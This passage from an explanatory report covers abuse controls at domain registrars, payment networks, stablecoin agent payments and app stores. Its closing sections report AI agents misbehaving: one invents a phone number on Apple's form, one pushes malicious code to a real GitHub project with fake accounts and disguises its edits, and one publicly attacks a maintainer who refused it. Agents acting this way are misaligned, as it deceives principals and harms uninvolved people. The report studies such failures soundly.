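The 49% applies only to advertised discounts, though people often quote it as the effect of any price cut. It also compounds with each dollar, so a $3 discount would go with 3.3 times as many phishing names and a $10 discount with more than 50 times as many. That is hard to believe, so the estimate is probably only useful for small discounts. The restrictions figure combines 14 conditions, such as showing an identity document, living in a particular region or belonging to a profession, so it doesn't measure the effect of an identity check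 alone.

### Why the large percentages shrink

The count model has no variable for a registrar's size. Suppose one registrar sells a million names, 5,000 of them for phishing, and another sells 200,000, with 1,000 for phishing. The first has five times as many phishing names, but the phishing rate is 0.5% at both. If large registrars are more likely to offer an API, some of the 401% is due to their size.

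Nosyk and colleagues also fitted a model that estimates the odds that an individual name is for phishing. Its sample of legitimate names follows market shares, so a registrar's size matters much less here. Names from registrars that offer an API have about 13% higher odds of being for phishing, but the confidence interval runs from 8% lower to 38% higher, so there is no clear difference. Confirming an email address or phone number, which went with 70% fewer phishing names in the count model, makes no visible difference either. Only discounts and restrictions still matter. Each dollar of discount raises the odds by 1.3%, and restrictions lower them by about 19%.

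The estimated effect of restrictions most likely falls from 63% to 19% because restrictions also keep honest buyers away. If an ending had 1,000 phishing names and 1,000 honest ones, and restrictions cut these to 370 and 460, phishing would fall by 63%, but the odds that a name is used for phishing would fall only from 1 to 0.8. ICANN wrote in its summary of the study, *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025), that restrictions did not appear to deter legitimate customers. That is hard to reconcile with the gap between the two estimates, and Nosyk and colleagues thought restrictions might put off people who want a quick registration.

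The model of individual names can underestimate the effect of an API, because it gives each registrar and each domain ending its own baseline, and those baselines may absorb part of the effect of the registrar's policies. The real effect could be well above 13%, though probably well below 401%.

Neither model establishes causation. ICANN stresses that the 401% figure is a correlation, and that the researchers knew which services each registrar offered but not whether phishers had used them. A registrar that wants to grow fast may offer an API, run discounts and do little to vet customers at the same time, which makes it hard to tell which of these attracted the phishers.

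The result for free security certificates is a reason for caution. A certificate makes a fake site look more trustworthy, so free ones should attract phishers, yet they were associated with 81% fewer phishing names. The registrars that offer them presumably differ in some other way, and the same could be true of registrars with APIs. NameSilo alone sold 40% of the phishing names in the data, so anything unusual about it strongly affects the results. The confidence intervals are probably too narrow as well, because the 1,066 pairs come from only a few dozen companies.

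### Where the abuse is concentrated

The consulting firm Interisle (2026) examined the 85 million domain names registered in 2025 under the generic endings that ICANN oversees, such as .com and .shop, rather than country endings such as .de. By May 2026, security companies had put 8.5 million of them, or 10%, on blocklists, which browsers and email providers use to block dangerous sites. Five registrars had sold half of the blocklisted names.

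Those five registrars also sold about 39% of all new names, so their share of the abuse partly reflects their size. The proportion of each company's own sales that ended up on blocklists varies much more, with 4.7% at GoDaddy and 88% at NiceNIC.

The largest sources of abuse also change. The table compares the INFERMAL team's full list of 28,000 phishing names with Interisle's figures.

| Registrar | Share of phishing names, Aug 2023–Jan 2024 | Share of blocklisted names created in 2025 | Part of its own 2025 sales blocklisted |
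|---|---:|---:|---:|
| NameSilo | 21% | 8% | 21% |
| Hostinger | 9% | about 1% or less | not given |
| Gname | 7% | 12% | 40% |
| NiceNIC | 7% | 2% | 88% |
| Namecheap | 6% | 10% | 8% |
| GoDaddy | 5% | 7% | 5% |
| Dynadot | 2% | 13% | 21% |

The top five registrars accounted for half of the total in both periods, but only NameSilo, Gname and Namecheap were in the top five both times. Hostinger dropped from second place to outside the top twenty, while Dynadot rose from fifteenth to first. Some of this movement may come from the two teams counting differently, since Interisle included malware and scams as well as phishing.

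A very small number of customers can produce such a change. Interisle estimates that 88% of the blocklisted names were bought in bulk, which it defines as ten or more names bought through the same registrar with no more than ten minutes between purchases. It attributes at least 100,000 names under the little-used ending .loan to FUNNULL, a company that supplied websites and hosting to scammers. Most of the suspect .loan names were registered through Dynadot. Similarly, but on a smaller scale, twelve accounts published over a thousand malicious agent skills on ClawHub.

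Interisle's total is probably too low. The FBI published a list of 332,000 names linked to FUNNULL, and only 57% of them had appeared on the blocklists Interisle monitors. After allowing for names that blocklists miss or haven't listed yet, Interisle projects that criminals bought about 20% of the names registered in 2025. That projection depends on the assumption that for every three blocklisted names there are two more that nobody has listed. Some of the study's sponsors, including Spamhaus and SURBL, supply blocklists, but others can repeat the count behind its lower figure of 10%.

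### The duty to act on reports

Registrars' duty to act on evidence of abuse took effect in April 2024. Over the next six months, ICANN opened 192 investigations, and its enforcement led to the suspension of over 2,700 names. By comparison, blocklists added roughly 4,000 newly registered names every day in one week of September 2025, according to OSIR's *ICANN* (2026), a blog post by a registrar that markets itself as built for AI. Registrars also suspend many names without pressure from ICANN, so the 2,700 is only a small part of what they remove.

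It is hard to say how quickly registrars remove the rest. The phishing names in the INFERMAL study stayed online for about an hour on average after a blocklist reported them, and the speed of removal was almost unrelated to how much abuse a registrar attracted. But the study excluded every name that was still online a month later, so it provides little evidence about registrars that don't respond at all.

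Interisle's case studies are much less encouraging. Of 76,892 blocklisted .loan names, only about 7% had gone offline before they were a year old. Interisle chose .loan because it had grown suspiciously fast, but the share was only 9% for .gift, which it picked at random from small domain endings with no history of heavy abuse. A report doesn't guarantee removal, although some of these names may have been blocklisted for scams outside the contract's definition of abuse.

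FUNNULL also kept buying domain names after the US government sanctioned it in May 2025. It bought some from American registrars, which the sanctions barred from dealing with it. Whatever identity checks those registrars used, they evidently failed to recognise a customer that was notorious in the industry.

ICANN can withdraw a registrar's right to sell domain names. According to NetBeacon's *What TrustName's Termination Tells Us About DNS Abuse Enforcement* (2026), it did this to Trustname on 27 August 2026, after trying for months to get the company to act on phishing reports. The penalty is strong, but it is slow compared with a phishing page, which can do its damage in an afternoon.

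### Checking a customer's other names

Under the present contract, a registrar that finds a phishing name doesn't have to check what else the customer has bought, so a criminal with 500 names can lose one and keep using the other 499. The GNSO, the part of ICANN that makes policy for generic endings, published draft rules in August that would change this (*DNSAM PDP 1 Initial Report*, 2026). A registrar with evidence of abuse on one name would have to investigate others that appear connected, for example through the same account, the same servers or a pattern in the names. The duty would not apply if somebody had broken into an honest customer's site.

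Such a check would find many related names. ICANN's researchers used only public data, and OSIR reports that 56.4% of the malicious names in their sample had at least one associated name. Interisle searched for names that resembled blocklisted ones and were registered through the same registrars at about the same time. It found 31,777 suspicious .loan names that were not on any blocklist, all of them still online. Registrars could do better than either team because they can also see payment details and contact information.

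The draft doesn't require registrars to share information with each other. If someone spreads 10,000 names evenly over ten registrars, a report about one name will expose at most 1,000 of them, and FUNNULL spread its purchases over several companies. Even a single registrar may not be able to see the connections between names it has registered. Spamhaus' *Domain Reputation Update* (2026) points out that a registrar that sells through resellers has no direct relationship with the customers and knows very little about them.

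The proposed check can also flag legitimate businesses that use AI agents. The public-data method looks for domains that were registered within seconds or hours of each other and share a registrar and nameservers (the machines that direct visitors to a site), then compares the wording of their names. Sam's forty domains for local versions of his service would match on every point if his agent bought them in one go. That does no harm if the registrar then looks at the sites and finds forty legitimate sales dashboards, but Sam would lose his domains if the registrar suspended everything that looked connected.

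The GNSO draft tells registrars not to assume that one person controls all names with certain shared attributes. Commenters broadly supported the checks but wanted stronger safeguards against weak connections between names, according to CircleID's *ICANN Commenters Urge Limits on Proposed Domain Abuse Checks*. ICANN's contracts don't require a registrar to hear an appeal if it gets this wrong, and the companies see no need for one, as Domain Brief's *CENTR wirbt bei ICANN für eine risikobasierte Prüfung der Domaininhaber* explains.

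### Limits on new customers

A check that begins with a report comes too late to protect the first victims, so in December 2025 the GNSO's council also approved a second policy process, on making new customers wait before they can buy names in large numbers. Murphy (2026), in *ICANN rules could hamper agentic AI domain regs*, quotes a draft charter under which "new or untrusted accounts" could not register names "at scale" until they had "demonstrated basic trustworthiness". The drafters have not yet defined any of these terms. They originally targeted API access but chose wording that would cover any technology.

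Murphy thinks the rules could limit what AI agents can do. A reader commented on the article that most registrars already protect their APIs well, so a rule would mainly affect the few that don't. The effect depends largely on where the limit on bulk purchases is set. Such a limit won't affect Sam's agent if it needs one name, but if it needs forty on the first day, it may have to wait unless Sam gives it access to an established account. The burden would fall mostly on agents that open a new account for each job, as they now can at Cloudflare. That burden seems modest, since few honest businesses need hundreds of names on the day they join a registrar.

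A bigger weakness is that the limit applies to each account. webhosting.today (2026) describes concern within ICANN that AI tools let people automate registrations across thousands of accounts. If a registrar allows ten names per new account, a criminal who wants 10,000 names needs 1,000 accounts. At $2 each, the names cost $20,000. If the registrar asks only for a British phone number, passing that check 1,000 times adds about $100, or half a percent. If it requires an identity check as strong as a cryptocurrency exchange's, at $200 or more per account, that adds at least $200,000. A limit on new accounts therefore does little to stop bulk registration unless accounts are expensive to replace.

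Discounts provide some evidence of this. Registrars often limit a discount to one domain name, and discounts with that limit were available for 4,423 of the phishing names in the INFERMAL study. The limit evidently didn't keep phishers away.

None of these rules will take effect soon. The working group planned to start reviewing comments on the linked-name checks in October 2026. According to NCSG (2026), its original timetable scheduled the draft for February 2027 and the final report by June 2027. The draft appeared six months early, so the rest may also move faster, but ICANN's board would still have to approve the rules. Murphy expects the limits on new customers to be approved at the end of 2027 at the earliest, and perhaps to take effect in 2028.

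Governments want to move faster on some points. At ICANN's October meeting in Bali, their advisory committee asked for the linked-name checks to be in force before the next batch of new endings goes live, as Domain Brief's *Die Regierungen wollen strengere Regeln gegen Missbrauch, bevor neue Endungen online gehen* reports. The committee also encouraged registrars to share information with each other, which would help with customers like FUNNULL. It wanted registrars to verify contact details before a name works, rather than within 15 days. Registrars are willing to discuss the deadline but remain sceptical.

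### Less abuse, or the same abuse elsewhere

In theory, a strict registrar will mostly send criminals to a laxer one. There is at least one clear example. China's registry once sold .cn names for 12 to 15 cents each. When it raised the minimum price to $10 and began demanding formal documents from buyers, spammers moved to other domain endings, according to earlier research that Nosyk and colleagues cite. The change reduced spam from .cn names at the time, but it is unclear how much it reduced spam overall.

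It may not have lasted either. ICANN notes that .cn still requires identity verification and is now among the most abused domain endings, while Denmark's .dk also verifies its customers and has little abuse.

GoDaddy provides a rough test of what happens when a registrar restricts its API. Anyone could use the API during the INFERMAL study, but by June 2024 GoDaddy had limited some features to customers who owned a minimum number of names or paid for a discount club. If open access had been the main attraction for abusers, GoDaddy's share of abuse should have fallen, but it was about 5% before the change and 7% in 2025. This is weak evidence, because the two figures count different kinds of abuse and GoDaddy may have grown or cut its prices, but it doesn't support the idea that closing an API cuts abuse to a fifth.

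Some registries seem able to grow without attracting many criminals. The number of .xyz names nearly doubled in 2025, to 8.7 million, and fewer than 4% of the new ones ended up on blocklists. This shows that a registry can keep abuse low on its own domain ending, but criminals who didn't buy .xyz names may have bought .top names instead.

The planned limits on new customers are more likely to reduce total abuse because they would bind every registrar that ICANN accredits, along with its resellers. If ICANN enforced them, criminals couldn't avoid them just by switching registrars. Some abuse would still move to country-code domains, which these contracts don't cover and which already account for about 18% of blocklisted names. Nosyk and colleagues expect that if strict identity checks became universal, criminals would use stolen identities or break into legitimate websites. Either is probably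 more work than buying a $2 name, so some of the less profitable schemes should become unprofitable.

To find out, somebody would have to track total abuse across all registrars and domain endings before and after the rules change. The GNSO draft recommends that ICANN review the linked-name checks after two years, but it advises against relying on total abuse alone and recommends focusing on how well registrars carry out the checks. Many other things do affect the total, but a review that looks mainly at compliance could find every registrar doing its checks properly while criminals bought their names somewhere else.

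## What happened when payment services were used to stop abuse

A criminal who loses a domain name can buy another for a couple of dollars. But anyone who sells something also has to collect payment, and researchers have measured the effects of making that difficult.

### Who checks a card payment

An online card payment involves at least five parties, as McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues explain in *Priceless* (2012). The customer gives a card number to the merchant. The merchant passes it, often through a payment processor, to its own bank, which uses a card network such as Visa to ask the customer's bank for approval. If the customer's bank agrees, it sets the money aside and typically sends it to the merchant's bank about a day later.

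An agent that buys something is on the customer's side of this chain. For each payment, the customer's bank checks the available funds, the amount, and the merchant's country and line of business.

An agent that sells something needs approval from the merchant's bank, which vets merchants because it bears the loss if customers dispute payments and the merchant has disappeared. The bank may refuse whole lines of business, such as online pharmacies. In 2012, an ordinary shop could pay under 2% of its revenue in card fees, while a risky merchant might pay 10% or more. The bank would commonly hold back another 10% of a risky merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines.

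### Tracing spam to three banks

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the part of the spam business that would be hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010, visited the sites and grouped those that looked alike. The sites sold drugs, fake luxury goods and pirated software. Most belonged to affiliate programs, which ran the shops and handled the payments while independent spammers brought in customers for a commission.

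The team then placed over 100 orders, each with a new prepaid Visa card. The card issuer supplied records showing which bank received the money. The 76 purchases with usable records went through only 13 banks. Three of those banks served the shops behind over 95% of the spam.

That figure is a share of spam, not of sales, and it assumes that all the shops in an affiliate program used the same bank. The test purchases revealed only two exceptions.

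Domain registrations were also fairly concentrated, and one Russian registrar, NauNet, handled almost 40% of the advertised domains. But a spammer whom NauNet turned away could choose from about 900 other registrars and buy names in bulk for under a dollar each. Far fewer banks would knowingly take these merchants, and the researchers found no payment provider that would set up a merchant in less than five days. The researchers kept placing orders for another four months. Many programs changed banks during that time, but only one of the banks they used was new to the researchers.

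### What complaints to the card networks did

The researchers thought that cutting shops off from their banks would hurt the trade, but they couldn't test this until brand owners began doing it in late 2011. A brand owner would buy a counterfeit of its own product from a suspect shop and report the purchase to the card network. The network then identified the merchant's bank and told it to act against the merchant or face fines.

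McCoy and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier study, obtained details of about 170 complaints. They compared these with their own attempts to buy from 25 drug programs and 15 pirated-software programs. They made 676 attempts over two years, and 429 succeeded. In all but a handful of cases, the merchant account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint.

When one of a program's accounts disappeared, the researchers also recorded what happened the next time they tried to buy from that program. Accounts also close for reasons other than complaints, so those that closed without a known complaint provide a comparison.

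| Next purchase after an account disappeared | Drugs, no complaint | Drugs, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through another bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |
| Number of accounts | 141 | 32 | 44 | 16 |

Complaints clearly forced drug sellers to change banks, but there is no evidence here that the complaints stopped them from selling. Software sellers were twice as likely to stop after a complaint, though with only 16 accounts that difference could be due to chance. Some shops had learned to spot test purchases, so a refused order didn't always mean a seller had lost its bank.

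The better evidence that the software campaign worked comes from the sellers. One program told its spammers in November 2011 that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. Soon after, a participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that all the pirated-software programs had closed. McCoy and colleagues think the campaign succeeded because the software company behind it pursued every program and then each new account they opened. No bank had a reason to take on a client certain to bring another complaint. The complaints about drugs were less thorough, and most of those sellers found another bank.

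The campaign also depended on a determined complainant, in this case a software company. Two programs that sold pirated software kept their banks by dropping that company's products and continuing to sell pirated copies of other companies' products. Many victims of online fraud have no legal department to make test purchases for them.

Other sellers hid what they were selling. A merchant's bank gives each merchant a code for its line of business, and at the start of the study close to 90% of drug sales carried the correct one. After Visa singled out the pharmacy codes for extra scrutiny, almost half of drug sales over eight months carried a false code, such as cosmetics or groceries, and in the last two months the share was closer to 70%. One pirated-software program took payments through the account of a Spanish car-rental agency. The tighter rule made the codes much less reliable, but it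 also put sellers at greater risk of losing their accounts, because many banks close a disguised account as soon as they learn of it, whoever reports it.

Sellers also lost money by avoiding test purchases. When one drug program began asking new customers for photo ID, a spammer who worked for it complained that only about 10% of orders were going through.

The study covers only card sales, so it doesn't measure how many people found pirated software some other way. But the approach has worked elsewhere. Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, studied services that knock websites offline for a fee, and concluded that interfering with their payments could limit their activity and make it riskier for them to accept money.

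### Whether a merchant account is still hard to replace

Payments were a stronger point of control than domains because a seller who lost an account could also lose the revenue the bank was holding back. If a bank holds back 10% of revenue for 180 days, a seller taking $500,000 a month has about $300,000 tied up at any time. McCoy and colleagues reported that programs forced out of a bank probably forfeited this money, in many cases more than $1 million. They could also spend weeks finding a new bank. By contrast, a test purchase cost the complainant a few tens of dollars.

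But that penalty falls mostly on large, long-running businesses. A scam that takes $5,000 in its first week and disappears forfeits $500. AI agents make small, short-lived shops more practical because they can build the next one cheaply in an afternoon.

A seller who looks ordinary can probably also get started faster now. The five-day minimum applied to merchants in risky lines of business, while an ordinary seller who joins Stripe through a platform can start with only basic details. The main remaining obstacle for an agent is therefore the legal identity.

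Criminals can buy a business bank account or set up a front company, as the UltraMob spyware's operators apparently did. But an illegally sold UK business account costs £900–2,000, several hundred times as much as a cheap domain. Payments therefore still look like a stronger point of control than domains, except against a fraudster who expects to make £10,000 before the bank notices.

### Lawful games and payment pressure

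Pressure on payment companies can also lead stores to remove legal material. In July 2025, the Australian campaign group Collective Shout published an open letter asking payment companies to stop serving game stores that sold games depicting rape and incest. Within days Valve, which runs the game store Steam, had removed many adult games and banned anything that might break the rules of its payment processors, card networks or banks. A smaller store, itch.io, hid all its adult games from search while it reviewed them, including free games that involved no card payment. It began to restore the free games about a week later.

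Mastercard denied that it had evaluated any game or required any restrictions, and said it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve replied that Mastercard had talked to the payment processors and their banks. Valve said the processors then rejected its policy of trying to sell any legal game, and cited a Mastercard rule about damage to its brand.

Both accounts could be true, because a card network can get a game removed without naming it. A store would lose most of its income without card payments but very little by removing a few hundred obscure games, so it makes sense for the store to remove anything doubtful. Nobody had to show in 2025 that any particular game was illegal, whereas the brand owners in 2011 had to show that a particular shop had sold a particular counterfeit.

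The same could happen with agents. If banks began fining processors for scams run by agents, the cheapest response would be to refuse every shop that an agent had set up, including honest ones like Sam's.

### Payments without a merchant's bank

Some of the sellers who lost card payments in 2012 tried Bitcoin, by all accounts without success. Digital money has since become more practical, largely because of stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold a steady value, usually one US dollar. FATF's *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) put the total value of stablecoins at over $300 billion. (FATF is the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering.)

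People and AI agents can keep stablecoins in wallets that no company manages. Payments between these wallets involve no bank or exchange that is legally required to check for money laundering.

The x402 protocol lets software pay for things on the web with stablecoins. A program asks a server for something, such as a page of data, and the server replies with a price. The program then repeats its request with a signed authorisation to pay. A company called a facilitator checks the authorisation, records the payment on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) and covers the transaction fee.

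The buyer doesn't need a card and the seller doesn't need a merchant account, so neither of the checks in the card system applies. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, points out that no human approves the payment either, which leaves no obvious place for a confirmation step or a review queue. The payments are also poorly suited to monitoring systems, because they fall below nearly every limit on value and exceed nearly every limit on volume. Hodge writes for TRM, which sells blockchain monitoring, but the problem is real for anyone whose alerts assume that a person is making the purchases.

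### How much agents spend

In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, the protocol's main blockchain, in the 280 days to 23 June 2026. The payments totalled $44.1 million, averaging about 32 cents each. These headline figures make it look as though agents already have a busy economy.

Most of these payments were not ordinary purchases. In 21% of them, a wallet paid itself or the money went round a closed loop. Another 64% went between wallets that appeared to be linked, for example by a shared funding source. The remaining 15% reached an apparently unconnected party. By value, at most $20.3 million was not provably circular, and only $187,861 demonstrably reached a service the researchers could name. Faking activity is cheap because the fees for all 136.7 million payments came to about $356,000, and the facilitators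 paid them.

Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* also gives a lower, adjusted total, and Hodge reached a lower one by removing payments in which the payer and recipient were the same, bulk transfers from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers.

| Count of x402 payments | Number | Value before filtering | Value after filtering |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ling and colleagues, Base only | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | at most $20.3 million |
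| Hodge, three blockchains | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | $25.6 million |
| Visa | 109.6 million | not given | $15.0 million |

Even the filtered totals include ordinary scripts, which leave the same record as agents. Hodge estimated that agents made between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remaining $25.6 million in payments, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million since May 2025. The lower estimate counts only wallets that made varied payments over several months and had paid more than one seller or joined a public register of agents. It would miss agents that pay for the same service every day, so the true amount may well be higher. Still, a single drug program could lose more than $1 million in held-back revenue when it left a bank, and agents may have spent less than that through x402 in over a year.

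There is also not much to buy. The main catalogue listed 25,163 services on Base, but two mass producers of listings accounted for over three-quarters of them. The listings led to just 811 recipients, only 249 of which had ever earned $10. An agent that needs hosting, a phone number and advertising would struggle to get them all this way. If an agent sells to the public, most of its customers will also want to pay by card.

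### Where someone can still refuse a stablecoin payment

The usual answer is that criminals eventually want ordinary money, which they normally get through an exchange. Under FATF's standards, exchanges should identify their customers much as banks do, but this check works only where countries enforce it. FATF (2026) reported in July that many countries with new laws on digital assets were still working to apply them, and that organised crime groups had used the gaps to move billions.

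An agent may not need ordinary money. If it earns stablecoins and spends them on computing power, it can keep running without an exchange. According to FATF, people have already bought prohibited goods directly with stablecoins, though FATF has little data on how common this is. Checks at exchanges will become less useful if more suppliers accept stablecoins.

The companies that issue the tokens are the remaining possible check. Hodge found that 99.6% of x402 payments by value used one stablecoin, USDC, so agents' payments depend on a single issuer even more than spam depended on three banks. Some issuers can freeze tokens in any wallet, including those that no company manages.

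In April 2026, US regulators proposed that stablecoin issuers must be able to block and freeze illegal transactions, even between people who aren't their customers (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026). Issuers wouldn't have to monitor those transactions or report suspicious ones, according to the law firm Sidley. A separate proposal in June would limit identity checks to an issuer's direct customers. Sanneh (2026), in *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers*, reports that the agencies considered wider checks unfeasible. The law behind these proposals, the GENIUS Act, takes effect on 18 January 2027, along with a first set of detailed rules on matters such as reserves and redemption, according to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026).

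Issuers would therefore act mainly when someone else reported a wallet, much as registrars act on phishing reports. A freeze cuts the owner off from the money in the wallet, which is a bigger loss than a domain. But a new wallet costs nothing and requires no proof of identity, so an agent that moves its earnings often would lose little.

To do better, an issuer would have to link wallets that belong together. The public ledger helps because it shows which wallets got their money from the same source, which is how Ling and colleagues found the circular payments. They warn that a legitimate company that funds thousands of customers' agents from one account produces the same pattern, so an issuer that froze every linked wallet would cut off those customers too.

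## Tests and incidents in which AI agents met real gates

People, perhaps helped by ordinary scripts, carried out almost all the abuse described so far. Only a few published cases show an AI agent dealing with a real gatekeeper. In one, researchers helped an agent publish a harmless app. In another, an agent tried to get malicious code past people nobody had told it to approach.

### A breathing app in 45 minutes

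In the first test of a project called CRUX, Kapoor and colleagues asked an AI agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They wanted to know whether it could handle both the programming and the paperwork of publishing software. The agent ran on OpenClaw with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and had full control of a virtual Mac. The researchers gave it an Apple developer account, a Gmail address and a GitHub account. They told it that this was a test and that they would count its avoidable requests for help.

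The agent took about 45 minutes to write an app for breathing exercises, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit everything for review. Apple approved the app ten days later.

The run cost about $991. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and the rest paid for the agent to check every five minutes whether Apple had reached a decision. Without being prompted, the agent later found a more efficient way to check, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. A spammer could check once a day and avoid most of the expense.

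The researchers spent another eight hours and $50 setting up the agent, but a spammer would need to do that only once. Over 1,000 apps, that is about half a minute and five cents per app.

Ten days is much longer than the average review time Apple reports. But a slow queue does little to hold back an agent, which can submit other apps while it waits.

### The steps that needed a person

The researchers had to step in five times. OpenClaw crashed once and needed a restart. Another time, the agent could not find login details it already had, and the researchers considered only this intervention avoidable. The other three came from Apple's requirements. Kapoor and colleagues say that Apple deliberately blocks simulated clicks on sensitive prompts, such as those that approve a two-factor login. Apple's policy also required a person to approve the app's release.

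| Step | Who did it | What it would take to do it 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| Open a developer account | Researchers | One legal identity, or many if Apple keeps closing accounts |
| Sign in and approve two-factor prompts | Researchers | A person with the right device, now and then |
| Write the app and privacy policy | Agent | Computing costs |
| Fill in the forms and submit | Agent | Computing costs |
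| Approve the release | Researchers | A few seconds per app |

Only the developer account is hard to replace. The two-factor prompt shows that someone with the right device was present at sign-in, but the agent didn't need that person for everything it did afterwards. When it lost track of its login details, it found an API key still on the virtual Mac and went back to monitoring the review without signing in again. At ten seconds each, a person could approve 1,000 releases in less than three hours. These steps ensure that a human is involved somewhere, but that human may not have looked at the app.

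### What Apple's reviewers let through

Apple asked for a phone number on its review form, and the agent entered a fake one reserved for use in fiction. It could have asked the researchers for a number, as it had for help with the login details. Kapoor and colleagues suspect that counting its requests for help encouraged it to invent an answer. They discovered the fake number only when they later reviewed the agent's logs. Apple still approved the app.

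An automatic check could have caught this number, since the ranges reserved for fiction are public, and a code sent to the phone would have caught any invented number. An agent that invents an answer on a form makes a false statement in its principal's name, so Sam could lose his developer account over something he never knew about.

The app also had a sound switch that did nothing, and its picture in the store had obvious formatting errors. Neither fault could hurt anyone, but Apple's reviewers are supposed to look for unfinished work, so they either missed them or tolerated them.

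Kapoor and colleagues told Apple's product security team about the experiment four weeks before they published it. They worried that spammers could soon use agents to submit thousands of apps.

### How much one approval proves

The experiment shows that an agent can get an app through Apple's review, but a single attempt gives little evidence of how often this would work. It could have succeeded even if only 5% of such attempts do. Apple also rejects only about 23% of all submissions, so approval is the normal result.

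The result also doesn't show how often Apple misses abuse, because the app was harmless. The reviewers raised no objections, so the researchers couldn't see how the agent would have handled a rejection. They think it might well have failed. An agent that can't work out why a reviewer refused its app is much less useful to a spammer than one that can fix the problem and resubmit.

The researchers made the task easy to find out what agents could do at their best. In particular, they opened the developer account themselves, so the agent never had to pass Apple's identity check.

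Earlier tests suggest it would have found this hard. In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that measure whether a model could copy itself onto other computers and keep running. To do that without help, a model would need money, computing power and accounts. The five models AISI tested could rent servers from cloud companies but struggled with "know your customer" checks.

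The strongest of the five, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. A model with only a 7% chance of success on each independent attempt would meet that threshold.

RepliBench is outdated as a measure of what models can do. By July 2026, a newer model was opening accounts on a real service without being asked to.

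### Malicious code and fake supporters

AISI tests models' hacking skills by having them retrieve a protected piece of data from a practice network. In July 2026 it ran one such challenge 122 times, using seven models. It left the models connected to the internet and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, to see the most they could do.

AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions, in ten of the runs, that went beyond the test and were directed at real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

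In the worst run, Mythos 5 failed to solve the challenge by the permitted means and targeted an open-source project on GitHub whose developers had no link to the test (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). It submitted malicious code as a proposed change, then created several fake accounts and used them to press the maintainer, who decides what goes into the project, to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name.

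The maintainer refused the code. The agent had also sent messages and files to other people, but AISI found no evidence that any of this caused real harm.

The test's design was partly to blame. According to Constantin, Anthropic said that a mistake in the instructions had ruled out the intended solution, which made the challenge very difficult or even impossible to solve within the rules. But AISI saw the same kind of conduct in some runs where the agent had the instructions it needed. Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment", meaning that the model did not reliably act as its developers intended.

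GitHub's sign-up checks failed to keep the agent out. But GitHub does not run automated checks on a first-time contributor's code until a maintainer approves them. Red Sky Alliance, a cybersecurity group, says the reviewer had a chance to catch the malicious code only because of this rule. The weak sign-up checks therefore did less damage than they might have, because GitHub gave the new account very little trust.

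The first action took place on 25 July, and AISI noticed the activity on 28 July, when its security team spotted unusual data leaving its systems. AISI stopped every run within an hour. It told GitHub, which confirmed that some of the agents' activity had broken its terms of service, and the two worked together to clear up what the agents had left behind.

One agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and agents in later runs found and used those accounts. If an account stays open after a failed attempt, the next agent can use it without having to get past the sign-up check, so closing abusive accounts quickly hinders later agents as well as the one that opened them.

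This reuse also makes it hard to calculate how often the problem occurs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) affected real people or organisations. But if one agent's leftovers encouraged another to misbehave, the nine runs were not independent, and the underlying rate could be lower.

An identity check would not have prevented the incident. The agent's principal, AISI, was a government institute with a legitimate purpose and would have passed any such check. The maintainer needed a way to reach AISI, which could probably have stopped the agent days earlier if the first suspicious message had led straight to it.

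### Volunteers as gatekeepers

Maintainers, many of them unpaid, control what goes into software that many other people install. In some ways they are well placed to catch abuse, because they can read the code, know their own project and want to keep it safe. They can also refuse a change without worrying about lost sales, unlike an app store or registrar turning away a customer.

But maintainers have little time, and they often work in public under their own names. In February 2026, an agent running on OpenClaw proposed a change to Matplotlib, a popular open-source tool for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal because the project had set that task aside for human newcomers. The agent researched his past work and published a blog post accusing him of hypocrisy and prejudice. The agent's operator later came forward but stayed anonymous.

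The attack didn't get the code accepted, and nobody suggested that the code was malicious, but it shows how refusing an agent can become unpleasant. An Apple reviewer is paid, and developers angry about a rejection don't usually know the reviewer's name. A volunteer who expects a public argument after each refusal may find it easier to accept doubtful changes or quit.

An agent can also use fake accounts to put pressure on a maintainer. A maintainer may reasonably conclude that a change is useful when three developers ask for it, but if one agent controls all three accounts, their support is worth no more than a single opinion. GitHub is much better placed than a volunteer to notice the connection, because it can see how and when each account signed up.

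We can't judge from one refusal how reliable maintainers are in general. Even if they rejected 97% of malicious changes, an agent that submitted one to each of 100 projects would probably get at least one accepted. Maintainers can lower those odds by warning each other, but an attacker who succeeds once may reach everyone who installs that project.

AISI thought that the agents had nearly succeeded in several cases, and that vigilant people had stopped them where no technical barrier would reliably have done so.

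### Why some models gave up

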